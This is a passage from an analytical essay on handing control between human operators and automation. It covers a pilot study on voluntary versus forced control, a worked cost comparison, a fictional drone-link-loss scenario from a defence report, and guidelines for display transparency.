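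Gaze time on the automated fuel task fell significantly, from about 26% with forced control to 13% with voluntary control. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust, and conclude that voluntary control increased trust. None of the other separate trust measures changed significantly, and the trust questionnaire showed no significant effect of either consent or transparency. Pilots who watched the fuel task less could equally have been complacent, since the software was designed to score only about 80% on it. The study cannot distinguish trust from complacency, because the automation never failed outright and nobody measured how quickly pilots noticed its errors.

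### Relief or consent

The first argument for adaptive control is that deciding whether to give up a task takes attention, so an overloaded operator may never get to it. Operators may also misjudge how overloaded they are. A forced change can even save an operator who has become incapacitated, as Vogl and colleagues acknowledge.

Supporters of adaptable control reply that every forced change is an indirect mode change, and that it comes when the operator is least likely to notice it. If the lumberjack effect is real, adaptive systems carry a further risk. They automate most when the operator is busiest, so a breakdown then would return the largest amount of work when the operator is least able to take it on.

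A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed change is unnecessary and $L$ the time lost recovering from an unnecessary one. Let $c$ be the time needed to answer a suggestion, $m$ the probability that the operator misses one that was needed, and $B$ the time lost by going without the help. If the operator rejects every unnecessary suggestion, the expected losses per change are

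$$\text{forced: } pL, \qquad \text{voluntary: } c + (1-p)\,mB.$$

Suppose that 60% of proposed changes are unnecessary, as with the detector described earlier, and that recovering from one takes 10 seconds. Suppose also that answering a suggestion takes 3 seconds and that going without needed help loses 60 seconds. Forced control then loses an average of 6 seconds per proposed change, and voluntary control loses $3 + 24m$, where $m$ is the fraction of needed suggestions that operators miss. Voluntary control is better if operators miss fewer than one in eight of the suggestions they need. If the detector improved so that only 20% of changes were unnecessary, forced control would lose 2 seconds, less than the time it takes to answer.

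The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often the trigger is wrong and how often busy operators miss a suggestion, both of which experimenters could measure. Vogl and colleagues report neither. Their software also had the simulation's script, so it probably timed its forced changes better than a system working from a pilot's heartbeat would.

As a compromise, designers could have the system request the pilot's approval and act if the pilot doesn't respond. This would help an incapacitated pilot, but a busy pilot who missed the warning would get an unrequested change. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced control for emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear reason on the display and a quick way for the pilot to take control back. An emergency rule is also easier to learn than a workload threshold, because the pilot can usually see what triggered it.

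### A drone that loses its link

Sometimes an outside event determines when control passes between the operator and the software. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a fictional soldier who flies an armed drone by video link against enemy armoured vehicles. Jamming often cuts the link during the final approach. The drone can finish an attack by itself, but its software cannot tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones because both sides use similar equipment.

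She keeps the autonomous mode off while the drone is over her own troops. A mistake about the mode would be dangerous there, even though the interface makes her confirm both the mode and the target. Near the enemy, she switches the mode on, confirms one vehicle as the target and keeps flying by hand. The video cuts out several hundred metres before the drone reaches the vehicle, earlier than she has seen before. Her teammate, watching through another drone, tells her that the vehicle is immobilized.

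The operator chooses the target and allows autonomous flight, but the failing link determines when her control ends. After that, she can't stop the attack. The loss of video makes the change obvious, unlike the loss of the satellite signal on the Royal Majesty, but she can't act on it. The agency calls this a "human-before-the-loop approach," in which people set the rules and priorities before they lose contact.

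Her decision can cover only what she knew when she made it. The agency asks what the drone would do if it lost sight of the vehicle, such as whether it would search for the same one or choose another. The answer isn't in the story, where the vehicles are raising large clouds of dust. If the software could choose another target, her confirmation of the first would do little to protect anyone else nearby. Before switching the mode on, she would need to know what the drone would do and have an estimate of how likely it was to hit the target in those conditions.

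The story ends well, but the only evidence of that comes from the second drone. Without it, she would not know whether her drone had crashed, hit the target or hit something else. A second source of information can confirm what happened, but here it could not have helped her prevent it.

### What should the operator see?

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, propose fourteen guidelines for displays. They say a display should always show the current mode, what the system does in that mode, the system's goals and what will make the mode change. In the aviator experiment, the display might have read, "Radio automatic because workload is high; returns to you below the green line." The researchers also say operators need enough time and the authority to intervene. A switch that returns control is of little use to an operator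 fully occupied by other tasks.

Jalaeian and colleagues based the guidelines on 120 articles and revised them twice after feedback from practitioners, eight in the first round and thirteen in the second. The practitioners used the guidelines to evaluate existing designs. These evaluations can show whether designers find the guidelines clear, but not whether operators make fewer mistakes with the resulting displays, which Jalaeian and colleagues say still needs to be tested.

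*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a nuclear power study that provides some direct evidence for transparency. Operators supervised a plant better when they could see which automatic components were running, how they worked and how they affected one another. But explanations take time to read, and Vogl and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that extra information may take up more attention than it saves, although their own data do not show this.

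These results are easier to reconcile if the state of the automation is treated separately from the reasons for it. Even the opaque display in the aviator study kept the switches pilots used to interact with the automation, so the study is not evidence for hiding the mode. A short, permanent label showing who is doing each task takes little attention. The workload graph and the thresholds could be shown on request, as Vogl and colleagues suggest for explanations in general.

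Presentation slides from NASA go further and state that transparency can reduce the greater problems that highly automated systems cause when they fail. This is plausible, but it depends on what has failed. If a radio task returns to manual control, a label can tell the pilot immediately. Showing the workload estimate does not help if the estimate is wrong, and the same is true of a track's stated uncertainty. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore want displays to show the system's output beside other information about the world, so that an operator can spot an error the system has not detected. For the aviators, that might have meant showing the recent error rate on each task next to the workload estimate.
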